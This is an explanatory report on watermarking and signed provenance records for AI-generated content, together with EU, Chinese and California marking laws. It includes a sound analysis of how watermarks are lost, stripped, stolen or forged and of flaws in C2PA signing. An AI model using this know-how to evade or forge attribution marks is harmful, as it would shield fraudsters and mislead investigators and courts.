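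These totals don't show what share of AI output carries a mark, because they exclude output from generators that don't add one. Anthropic mentions that around 190 organisations have signed the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content, but that figure counts promises and gives a small company the same weight as Google. Measuring coverage would require sampling output from the generators people use and checking it for marks.

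| Company | Watermark in late 2026 | Who can check for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | SynthID | Anyone with a suitable account, for images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | SynthID for images and audio; its own textGrain for text | Anyone, for images and audio |
| Nvidia and Kakao | SynthID | Anyone with a suitable account, through Google's detector |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID for text, with its own key | Approved organisations |
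| Meta | Its own Content Seal | Anyone, through Meta's detector |
| ByteDance | Its own invisible marks | Anyone, through TikTok's preview site |

Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026, after more than a year of testing with journalists and researchers. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. ElevenLabs is not on that list, so the detector might miss a voice clip like Carpenter's even if ElevenLabs had marked it.

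Google's public SynthID detector doesn't accept text, although the version for early testers did, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. OpenAI started watermarking text in the EU in October 2026. Its watermark is harder to detect in edited or short passages, according to *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this watermark, textGrain, matches or beats SynthID for text. A detector for one can't find the other.

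Anthropic limits its text detector to organisations such as regulators, police, newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, plus some businesses that need it to comply with EU law, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. An investigator with a suspicious text therefore has to guess which company to ask. The search is easier for a picture, but it may still take several detectors, and the investigator learns little if none finds a mark.

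### From a model to a user

All Claude users share the same text watermark. Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything that could identify a person, an organisation or a chat. This is partly a choice, since a company could give each customer a separate key or hide an account number in the watermark. But identifying a user takes far more evidence than identifying the model that wrote the text.

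The green-list test gives one yes-or-no result, or one bit. A mark needs 30 bits to tell a billion users apart, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Suppose the software divides a 510-word text evenly, so that 17 words carry each bit, and a majority of green words means "yes". With the same 65% bias as before, the detector reads any one bit correctly about 90% of the time, but it gets all 30 right only about 4% of the time. Error-correcting codes would improve on this.

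Separate keys use the words more efficiently, because the whole text counts as evidence for or against each user. But the detector then has to test a billion keys, and each could match by chance. To keep the overall chance of a false match at 1%, the false-match rate for each key has to be 1 in 100 billion.

| Length, with 65% green words | *z* | False-alarm rate for one key | False matches expected among a billion keys |
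| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 words | 3.00 | 1 in 740 | 1.35 million |
| 200 words | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 | 11,000 |
| 300 words | 5.20 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 500 words | 6.71 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 |

The 200-word text that was enough to identify a model would match about 11,000 innocent users. Even 500 words would often be too few, because the number of green words varies from text to text and only about half of marked texts that long would reach the required score. To catch 95% of them, the detector would need about 760 words, a length few scam messages or fake comments reach.

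User keys would work much better for checking a list of suspects than for searching a whole customer base. With 100 suspect accounts, investigators could keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 1% by allowing a rate of 1 in 10,000 per key, which requires only about 150 words of text.

A picture can hold a longer hidden message than a few hundred words of text can. The message in Google's image watermark is adjustable, and *SynthID-Image* mentions adapting it to different models, users and deployments. A watermark that identifies the user is therefore more plausible in images than in text, though it would also put an identifier in every harmless picture.

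An investigator can also trace output to a user without a user-level mark. The investigator uses the shared mark to identify the company, which can then search its logs for the output, much as a signed call can be traced to a phone company's customer records. This reduces privacy, because the company has to keep what its users generate. Dathathri and colleagues raise this concern about a related method, in which a company checks suspicious text against a record of everything its model has written.

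### How marks get lost

Many marks disappear without anyone trying to remove them. Anthropic expects its text mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. It also lists paraphrase, translation and mixing with other writing as reasons a detector might find nothing. On six older Claude models, the mark may also be unreliable when a developer changes certain settings. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) states more generally that, for a mark to be detected, the text must contain a long enough stretch close to what the marked model produced.

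Anthropic adds that once every word has changed, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point about an essay, but it matters less for a scam script, which does the same harm after a rewrite.

Image watermarks have similar problems. The European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight (2026) reports that SynthID's detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis, which found that Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. People very commonly crop pictures before sharing them, so a mark that can't survive cropping will often be missing even when nobody tried to remove it.

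Deliberate removal is harder to measure. Internet users have released tools that they say remove SynthID marks, and Constantin cites a report that removal works in some cases. Neither source gives a success rate. Google's 99.72% figure covers alterations that its researchers chose, but an attacker can look for others.

A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a file is genuine. Marks that survive can still be useful because many offenders are careless. Someone like Kramer, who relied on a false caller ID to hide his identity, might never think about a watermark.

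### Forged marks

A forged mark can put the blame on someone innocent, and the false-alarm rates above do not protect against this. The figure of 1 in 100 billion is the chance that unmarked text matches a key by luck, but a forger creates the match deliberately. A successful forgery could produce an extremely high score, and a court that took the score at face value would be nearly certain that the wrong party was responsible.

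In an attack called watermark stealing, someone learns enough about a watermark from a model's output to imitate or remove it. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites 2024 work on this attack by Jovanović and colleagues. An attacker may also learn from a public detector, since each result shows whether an attempt worked. This is a good reason for the daily limits and the ban on automated bulk checks that Rijo reports for Google's detector.

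With the text methods described here, the same secret key creates and detects the mark. If a company gave the key to the police or an expert witness, they could check texts themselves, but they could also forge the mark. So the company keeps the key, runs the test itself and reports the result. A defendant then has to trust a company that may prefer to blame a customer rather than its own security.

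Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 is watermarked. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tested whether an independent expert could check this claim without the key, using only prompts and responses from Claude models. A published test for watermarks found none in Fable 5.1 in any of ten initial set-ups. A possible reason, based on experiments with another model, is that some watermarking software could skip the mark at exactly the point where the test looks for it.

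Desyatirikov then redesigned the test and found a strong pattern in Fable's word choices that was absent from two other Claude models, presumably unmarked at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough that the result counted as "inconclusive" under rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked model from another developer also showed a pattern of about the same size. When Anthropic later marked the two other Claude models, one of them acquired a pattern like Fable's, which supports the watermark explanation. After thousands of queries, an expert still could not settle whether Fable was watermarked, let alone whether a particular text was genuine.

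The company's logs offer some protection against forged watermarks. If someone forges Claude's watermark on a text, a search of complete logs should find no request that produced the text. A watermark that identifies individual users would need the same check, because a forger who could imitate a user's key could frame that person. It would be unwise to punish anyone based on a watermark alone.

A genuine mark can mislead as well. If someone writes an essay and has Claude translate it, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Google's sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI", which covers both an invented scene and a retouched real photograph. A politician caught on video could point to such a mark to dismiss authentic footage as fake.

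### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models are the largest gap. Dathathri and colleagues emphasise that SynthID's text watermark leaves training alone and changes only the step that picks each word, so the mark is not part of the model. Google runs that step for Gemini on its own servers, so users can't switch the mark off. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs the step on their own computer and decides whether to mark anything. The image watermark is also a separate step, which the operator can leave out.

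Desyatirikov's experiments illustrate this. Desyatirikov ran Qwen, an open-weight model, with and without SynthID to get marked and unmarked text for comparison. The software is free, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced its plan to release it so that other developers could build it into their models. It helps developers who want their output to be recognisable, but a fraudster has no reason to install it.

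A developer could try to build the watermark into the model itself by training it to write as if the watermarking software were running. Desyatirikov mentions research on such methods. Every downloaded copy of such a model would start with the watermark, but anyone with a copy can train it further, which might weaken or erase the watermark. This would also not help with the unmarked models that people have already downloaded, because no developer can recall them.

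Marks on the big companies' tools could still be worthwhile if they pushed offenders towards worse or more expensive tools, much as pressure on internet phone companies pushed some robocallers to SIM boxes. But an offender with a suitable open-weight model may lose very little by switching. Phone companies could also eventually refuse every unsigned call, because an honest caller's phone company can sign. Online platforms have no equivalent remedy, since refusing every picture without an AI watermark would block ordinary photographs too.

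## Content Credentials, the signed record of a file's origin

Most watermarks show little more than which company's tool made a file. A provenance record, which is signed and attached to the file, can also show how, when and with what tool somebody made or edited it. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organisations set up in 2021. The coalition's public name for the records is Content Credentials.

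The coalition had over 300 members by September 2025, according to C2PA (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first consumer camera with the feature, a Leica, to October 2023. Adobe's editing programs and several AI image generators now add records too.

### One picture, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a picture of a burning polling station, crops it in a photo editor and emails it to a newspaper. If both programs follow the standard, the steps are these:

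1. The image generator writes a list of statements about the picture, called assertions. One of them records the action ("created") and gives generative AI as the source.
2. The generator computes a hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone altered the file. The hash goes into the record and ties it to this picture.
3. The generator signs the record with a private key, adds a certificate from the authority that approved the key, and embeds everything in the file. The standard calls the complete record a manifest.
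4. The photo editor checks the first record when it opens the picture. After the crop, it writes a second record with a new hash, an entry for the edit and a copy of the first record, and signs it with its own key.
5. The newspaper's checking program, called a validator, computes the hash again, checks the latest signature, and follows the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

The newspaper can still check the signature on the first record. But without the uncropped picture, it can't check that the record belonged to that picture, so it has to rely on the photo editor's note that the two matched when the editor opened the file.

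If someone crops the picture with a program that ignores the standard, the hash no longer matches. A program that follows the standard may then sign a new record for the cropped picture. According to C2PA, the new signer also implicitly vouches for the crop, even though another program made it.

The trust list names the authorities that may issue certificates, much as the phone industry limits who can certify companies to sign calls. To get a certificate, the maker of a camera or program must go through C2PA's conformance programme. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants sign a legal agreement and submit documents about their product's security, and the certificate then carries one of two assurance levels.

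C2PA describes the requirements as stringent in its *FAQs*, but Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) recorded that applicants in the first phase would simply assert that they met them, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. A year later, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), found that certification still relied largely on companies' own reports and that nobody examined the source code.

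### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that someone who controls a particular key signed it, and that nobody has since changed the parts of the file it protects. It does not certify that the signed information is correct (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026), so a photograph of a staged event can have a valid record.

The record usually doesn't identify a person. The signature normally comes from the maker of the device or software, and the core standard leaves out the identity of individuals and organisations to protect privacy. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* sets out an extension for people who want to be named, as a news photographer may. They add a second signature with their own credential. Because the extension is optional, fraudsters won't use it.

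A record therefore supplies the first of the three links in attribution, from the output to the tool. An investigator who finds an AI company's signature on a fake video knows which company to ask for logs. A watermark can supply the same link, but a signature has an advantage as evidence because anyone can check it with the public key without being able to forge it, whereas the secret key used to check a text watermark can also be used to forge one.

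A missing record, like a missing watermark, proves very little, because people can remove records. C2PA acknowledges that its standard does not protect against complete removal.

### What platforms do with the record

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* tested whether these records survive on social media. Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They posted the video on eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, but viewers had to click to see the notice in the description, and it did not mention AI.

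Several of these platforms belong to companies that help run C2PA. Google, Meta, Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) and OpenAI all had seats on its steering committee.

One video is a small sample, but larger tests also found poor labelling. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in the autumn of 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

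IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, worked out from the second audit why the results varied so much. OpenAI and Google put the information in a C2PA record, though in different versions of the format. Meta used an older, unsigned photo metadata field that IPTC maintains.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform seemed to recognise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records, but not the older field |
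| Pinterest | 67% | The older field and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's output, but not the older field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the older field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The older field, but not C2PA records |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised output from two of the three companies, which probably explains why both scored 67%. These failures look fixable. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places, and its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority.

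The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta created to review its content decisions, was concerned by reports that Meta applied the standard inconsistently, even to the output of its own AI tools. It also found that a video received the basic AI label only if the user disclosed the use of AI or someone referred the case to a policy team.

A better score for labels wouldn't necessarily help an investigator, because a platform can read a record, add a label and then delete the record. Viewers may see the label, but an investigator who downloads the video has no signature to check and must ask the platform whether it kept the original. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

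TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). X began testing automatic detection of AI posts in November (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). In December, Instagram made users more responsible for labelling their own posts (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026). Instagram's approach relies on offenders to report themselves, as does the 1991 rule requiring robocallers to state who they are.

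### Finding a lost record again

Platforms often remove the record without meaning to hide anything. When they resize or compress an upload, they publish a new file that lacks the original's record. Taking a screenshot also loses the record, much as older phone networks drop a call's signature.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record elsewhere and find it again from the picture itself. There are two ways to do this:

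- **A watermark.** The toolmaker hides an identifier in the picture and stores the record in an online repository. Software later reads the identifier from a copy of the picture and looks up the record.
- **A fingerprint.** Software computes a description of the picture's visible content that stays nearly the same after resizing or compression, and searches a repository for a close match. This adds nothing to the picture.

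*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains why it is useful to combine a watermark with a signed record. The watermark holds less information but may survive long enough to lead back to the record. If the two disagree, a reviewer also has a concrete reason to investigate.

A recovered record is weaker evidence than an embedded one. The platform's copy differs from the original file, so its hash won't match, and someone has to judge whether the two pictures are the same. C2PA recommends that a person review any record found by fingerprint, because the match is approximate. *Authenticated Contradictions* also cites research on pictures designed to match someone else's record and so appear to have its legitimate history.

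The method also works only if somebody stored the record and the investigator can find the repository. C2PA doesn't run a central repository. It publishes a common way to query repositories, but in September 2025 its members were still discussing how software should find the right one.

### The Nikon incident

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs, a service aimed mainly at news organisations and creators. Nikon suspended the service nine days later. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) links the decision to a discovery by Z6III owner Adam Horshack, who had got his camera to sign a picture made up mostly of an image from an unsigned source.

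PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing certificates to more cameras. Horshack then produced a signed, entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. This also affected honest photographers, because forged pictures carried the same kind of signature as real ones and Nikon had no easy way to separate them.

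C2PA's *FAQs* state that faking a record would require breaking current cryptography. Horshack got a genuine signature on a false statement without breaking any, and Lingo's A attestation on the calls in Biden's cloned voice was also a genuine signature on a false statement. But Lingo's signature led to a company whose customer had records that led to Kramer. A camera maker may know who registered a camera, but not necessarily who used it or where the picture came from.

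Revoking the certificates was also less effective than removing a phone company from the FCC's register, which binds every other phone company. Revocation works only if validators check for it, and nobody can force all of them to do so. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues checked an AI image that Horshack had signed with it. Adobe's validator reported a valid signature, another reported an invalid one, and neither mentioned the revocation. heise online's *Photo news* had also noted that other checking sites still accepted the forgeries.

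Checking whether a certificate has been revoked is optional by design. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, explains that an online query about a certificate can reveal which file someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could protect privacy better by downloading a full list of revoked certificates. The standard forbids such lists on the grounds that they can be large and slow to download.

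Google's Pixel camera app had the same problem as Nikon's device. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI image that the app had signed as an unedited photograph, even though the app has the conformance programme's highest rating. Camera makers are adding further checks. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, for example, can test whether the subject of a still photograph was three-dimensional or a flat picture on a screen. That should catch someone who photographs a screen, but probably not someone who tampers with the camera.

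Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses that matter for evidence. They replaced the trusted time stamp on a signed image, and a validator displayed the new date without a warning. An image from an Arizona election office's trial passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months. Under C2PA's design, a trusted time stamp can keep a record valid after its certificate expires, but only if somebody adds the time stamp before then. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They say version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

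### Journalists and dissidents

Human rights groups such as WITNESS, which works with people who film abuses, worry that the records could reveal too much. A photograph's record may include the time, place and camera. If police seize or download the file, those details could help them find the photographer, even if the record contains no name. A government could also require people to attach their names.

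In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum report, Kaye and Dixon (2025) point out that C2PA's own study of possible harms includes loss of control over personal data and suppression of speech. They also warn that companies can disregard the standard's privacy guidance when building products. If audiences come to expect a record, fewer people may believe footage from a dissident who removed the record for safety.

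C2PA replies that records are optional, that the core standard leaves out personal identity, and that users can remove details. Its explainer describes someone who films police violence at a protest and sends the footage to a human rights organisation. The organisation removes the information about that person, and a court can still check the rest of the record. C2PA also denies that it intends to create a "two-tier media ecosystem". But when it addresses whether people should distrust media without a record, it answers "Maybe", so a dissident who publishes without one could still be distrusted.

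The optional features help only if the software offers them and the user knows about them. Recovery methods could also undo them. If a watermark leads to a stored copy of the original record, deleting the record from the file doesn't delete the location from the repository. C2PA leaves privacy policy to whoever runs the repository.

Protecting privacy has also made forgery easier. The standard lets a device leave certain details outside the signature so that the user can remove them later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro does this with location, and Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location without invalidating the signature. They argue that additional signatures would allow the same removals without allowing this forgery, so the conflict between privacy and security may be partly due to poor design. The conflict over names is harder to solve through design, because a rule that lets dissidents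 stay anonymous also protects fraudsters.

### Why platforms accept unsigned files

A phone company that blocks suspicious calls helps its own customers, because they are the people receiving the calls. Phone companies can't yet refuse all unsigned calls, but they have reason to work towards refusing them.

Platforms earn money from what their users post. A platform that refused unsigned files would turn away old photographs, screenshots and pictures from most existing phones, nearly all of them harmless, and users could post them on a rival platform instead. Refusing unsigned files might become possible in the distant future, since cameras can sign ordinary photographs, but the first platform to try it would lose a great deal of material and stop few offenders.

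Platforms can lose goodwill even by labeling posts. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta used signals of this kind to label posts, then changed the label to the vaguer "AI Info" after a backlash. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies digital forgeries, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

People whom others impersonate have the strongest reason to sign what they publish. In October 2026 the UK government announced in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* that it would try attaching records to some of its own material. If it eventually signs everything it publishes, a video of a minister without a record will look suspicious, at least to people who know to check. This could help expose an impersonation without identifying the impersonator, but only if platforms preserve the government's records.

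Preserving a record would burden a platform much less than refusing unsigned files, because a typical record adds only kilobytes to a file and the platform wouldn't have to turn anyone away. Platforms mainly lack a reason to preserve records, which a legal duty could provide.

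## Marking laws in the European Union, China and California

The EU, China and California now require AI companies to mark what their tools produce, but the marks differ in how much they reveal about the source. The EU requires only that the mark show AI was involved, while California also requires it to name the company and the system. China requires the company's name or code and a content number. Chinese companies must also verify their users' identities, so an investigator can use that number to trace content to a person.

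| | European Union | China | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, with major changes on 30 September |
| Content that needs a hidden mark | Text, images, audio and video | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Images, audio and video |
| What the mark must convey | AI generated or altered the content | AI generated the content; the provider's name or code; a content number | The provider, the system and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content |
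| Visible label | On deepfakes and some text, from professional users | Where the public might otherwise be confused | None |
| Duties of online platforms | None under the AI Act | Look for marks and add labels | From 2027, show the origin data and keep it |

### The EU's duties for providers and deployers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. Providers must mark the output so that software can detect it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists exceptions, including source code and standard editing.

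Deployers must give deepfakes a label that people can see or hear. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 that explains how to comply. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), the Code treats no single marking technique as sufficient and calls for at least two layers where necessary, such as a watermark and a record in the file's metadata (the descriptive data stored with it). Providers who sign must also give users, authorities, researchers and news organisations a way to check for their marks. They may also offer forensic detection, according to Munch's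 *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

Article 50 requires only that software can detect the output as "artificially generated or manipulated", according to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The mark does not have to identify a user, or even the provider. In practice the mark usually leads to a company, but Article 50 doesn't require that company to keep logs that would link the output to an account.

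This fits the purpose of the law, which can be met without naming the content's maker. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the duties should reduce deception, impersonation and fraud by telling people when they are looking at AI content.

The exception for personal use exempts many possible offenders. The Commission's example is someone who generates deepfakes and spreads them on social media. That person has no duty under the AI Act to label the deepfakes unless they regularly earn money this way or otherwise act professionally. Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden call, would probably have counted as a deployer. A student who made the same recording for fun and posted it would not, though other laws might apply.

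The labelling duty also covers professional users outside the EU who can foresee that Europeans will see their output. Under the non-binding Guidelines, posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough to meet this condition. If a network like the one that sends fake influencer videos to Canadians began targeting Europeans, its operators could be required to label every video. But an authority would have to find the operators before it could penalise them for omitting the labels.

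### Who signed the EU Code

As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI content the Code covers.

ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden recording, is not on the list. Nor are the image generator Midjourney, TikTok's owner ByteDance or the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek. Companies may legally decline to sign, but they must then show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

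The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking. The delay did not apply to new systems or to the duty to label deepfakes.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A start-up with €2 million in turnover risks at most €60,000. The lower cap protects honest small companies from ruin, but it also limits the penalty for those that ignore the rule on purpose.

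National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles only some cases, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model. A national authority will usually handle a small app that runs on another company's model. The full marking duty began only on 2 December, so it is too early to judge how well any of these bodies enforce it.

### How China's label can lead to a person

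China's system combines two sets of rules. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* explains that the older Deep Synthesis Provisions introduced hidden and visible labels, and that the 2025 labelling Measures specify where the labels go and what they contain. Four government bodies issued the Measures, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

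Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires providers to put a hidden label in the metadata of each file. Suppose the police find a fake video of a collapsed bridge with its label intact. They could trace it in three steps:

1. The label gives the provider's name or code and a content number.
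2. The provider looks up the number in its records and finds the account that generated the video.
3. The provider's identity check connects the account to a person.

The label supplies only the first step. The second depends on whether the provider's records connect content numbers to accounts. The third comes from the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which cover identity verification, according to the compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions. For example, a provider can verify a user through a mobile number, since Chinese mobile numbers are registered to identity documents.

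The label shows the provider and the number but not the user's name. The provider holds the name, so only someone who can make the provider look it up can learn it.

In China, users can ask a provider for content without the visible label. Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025) reports that the provider may agree if its user agreement explains the user's duties and it keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* describes the same rule and adds that the agreement must make the user responsible for labelling. The exception doesn't mention the hidden label, so that should remain in the file. The public may lose a warning, but the log should help the authorities find whoever received the file. Providers only have to keep the log for six months, so it may be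 gone if the authorities discover the misuse later than that.

Platforms have to look for hidden labels when users upload files. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* describes three grades of label that they then add:

- **Confirmed:** the platform found a hidden label.
- **Possible:** it found none, but the user declared that AI made the content.
- **Suspected:** it found no hidden label and the user declared nothing, but there are other signs of AI.

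The platform also adds its own metadata, which can include its name and a content number. If the original label is missing, investigators can use this metadata to trace the person who posted the file, though somebody else may have made it.

Like other metadata, the compulsory hidden label doesn't survive a screenshot. It may also be easy to forge, because Article 5 does not require the label to contain a digital signature, so a forger might be able to write in another company's code. The police should discover this if they check the company's records first. The identity check can also point to the wrong person if the real user has borrowed or bought somebody else's account.

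### California's three statutes

California passed SB 942, its AI Transparency Act, in 2024. The Act was due to take effect in January 2026, but in 2025 AB 853 postponed it to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. Less than two months after the Act took effect, SB 1000 rewrote much of it.

SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is open to the public in California. The text of the bill (CalMatters, 2026) requires images, audio and video to carry a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", though the whole duty applies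 only where it is technically feasible. Minor changes, such as cropping or colour correction, don't count as AI alteration, so fewer authentic photographs should carry an AI mark because someone used AI to tidy them up.

Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the bill's author argued that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Both are probably right, but only the hidden disclosure matters for tracing an offender.

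The unique identifier could serve the same purpose as China's content number if a company stored it with the user's account. The Act doesn't require that, and its privacy rules discourage it. Each provider must offer a free tool that reads the hidden disclosures in its content, and the tool may not reveal personal information unless the person agrees. Before people agree, the provider must warn them that they can't retract the information from copies already in circulation.

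The Act also bars providers from making access to their AI systems conditional on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Taken literally, this would stop an AI company from requiring a phone number or a payment card, since it needs neither to mark a picture. A court would probably read the provision more narrowly, because legislators are unlikely to have meant to ban paid subscriptions. Until one does, a company runs some legal risk if it checks the identities of its Californian users, as China requires for users there.

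Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million, which is a serious sum for a start-up but negligible for Google. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on one office. Congress could override the Act with a federal law.

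From 1 January 2027, California will require large online platforms to detect origin data that follows recognised standards and show it to users. Platforms must also let users view or download the data and must not remove it, according to the summary of AB 853 in CalMatters' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). They had no such legal duty when all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test deleted the origin data from a Sora video. Camera makers' obligations begin in 2028, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks.

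### Whether a mark should lead to a person

One reason for marks to identify only the AI tool, not its user, is that this is enough to warn people. A voter who learns that AI generated a video of a politician can discount it without knowing who made it. Marks without personal information are also safer to put in billions of harmless files and to let anyone read. If a file turns out to be part of a crime, the police can still ask the company that runs the tool for its account records, as US investigators did with phone companies.

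A mark can reveal private information about a person even when it names only a tool. Disability Rights California pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices instead of natural speech. An AI mark on their recordings could make their own words look synthetic and disclose a disability. The legislature responded by exempting systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029.

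If a mark identifies only the tool, police must ask the company who used it, and the company may have no useful account records. Neither Article 50 nor California's Act requires a company to know its users or to keep a log that matches outputs to accounts. A free service that requires no sign-up could comply fully with either law and still be unable to identify the user.

China's approach fills that gap without putting a name in the file. Its structure resembles that of the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggested for AI agents, but it differs mainly in who decides when to release a name. Someone who makes an AI cartoon mocking an official can be traced in the same way as someone who clones a voice to commit fraud, and a Chinese provider would struggle to refuse a police request. A country with independent courts could require a judge's order for each name. Even then, the records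 could leak, or a later government could change the rules for access.

The extra link should deter ordinary users, who sign up with their own phones and would be embarrassed or prosecuted if someone traced a fake to them. It would probably deter organised fraudsters less, because they can buy other people's accounts, much as robocallers take other companies' names. A real-name rule may therefore mainly restrain the less dangerous offenders. Still, many people who make deepfakes of classmates or colleagues are ordinary users, and they do considerable harm.

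### Evidence on compliance

In China, large companies acted when the Measures took effect. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reported that Zhipu, an AI developer, was putting visible and hidden labels on everything its tools generated. SenseTime was tagging its digital humans and giving its partners software to add labels. Douyin, ByteDance's video app for China, required creators to declare AI content and used detection tools to find content they hadn't declared. Xiong, in *The Label Mandate*, says Douyin users see the resulting label more and more often.

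These accounts show that the companies built labelling systems, but not what share of AI content goes unlabelled. To measure compliance, someone would have to upload a sample of AI files, with and without their hidden labels, and count how many the platforms detected.

In the EU, the best evidence so far is what companies have added to their products. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text as the new duties took effect. OpenAI began watermarking text in the EU in October. That timing and location are hard to explain without Article 50.

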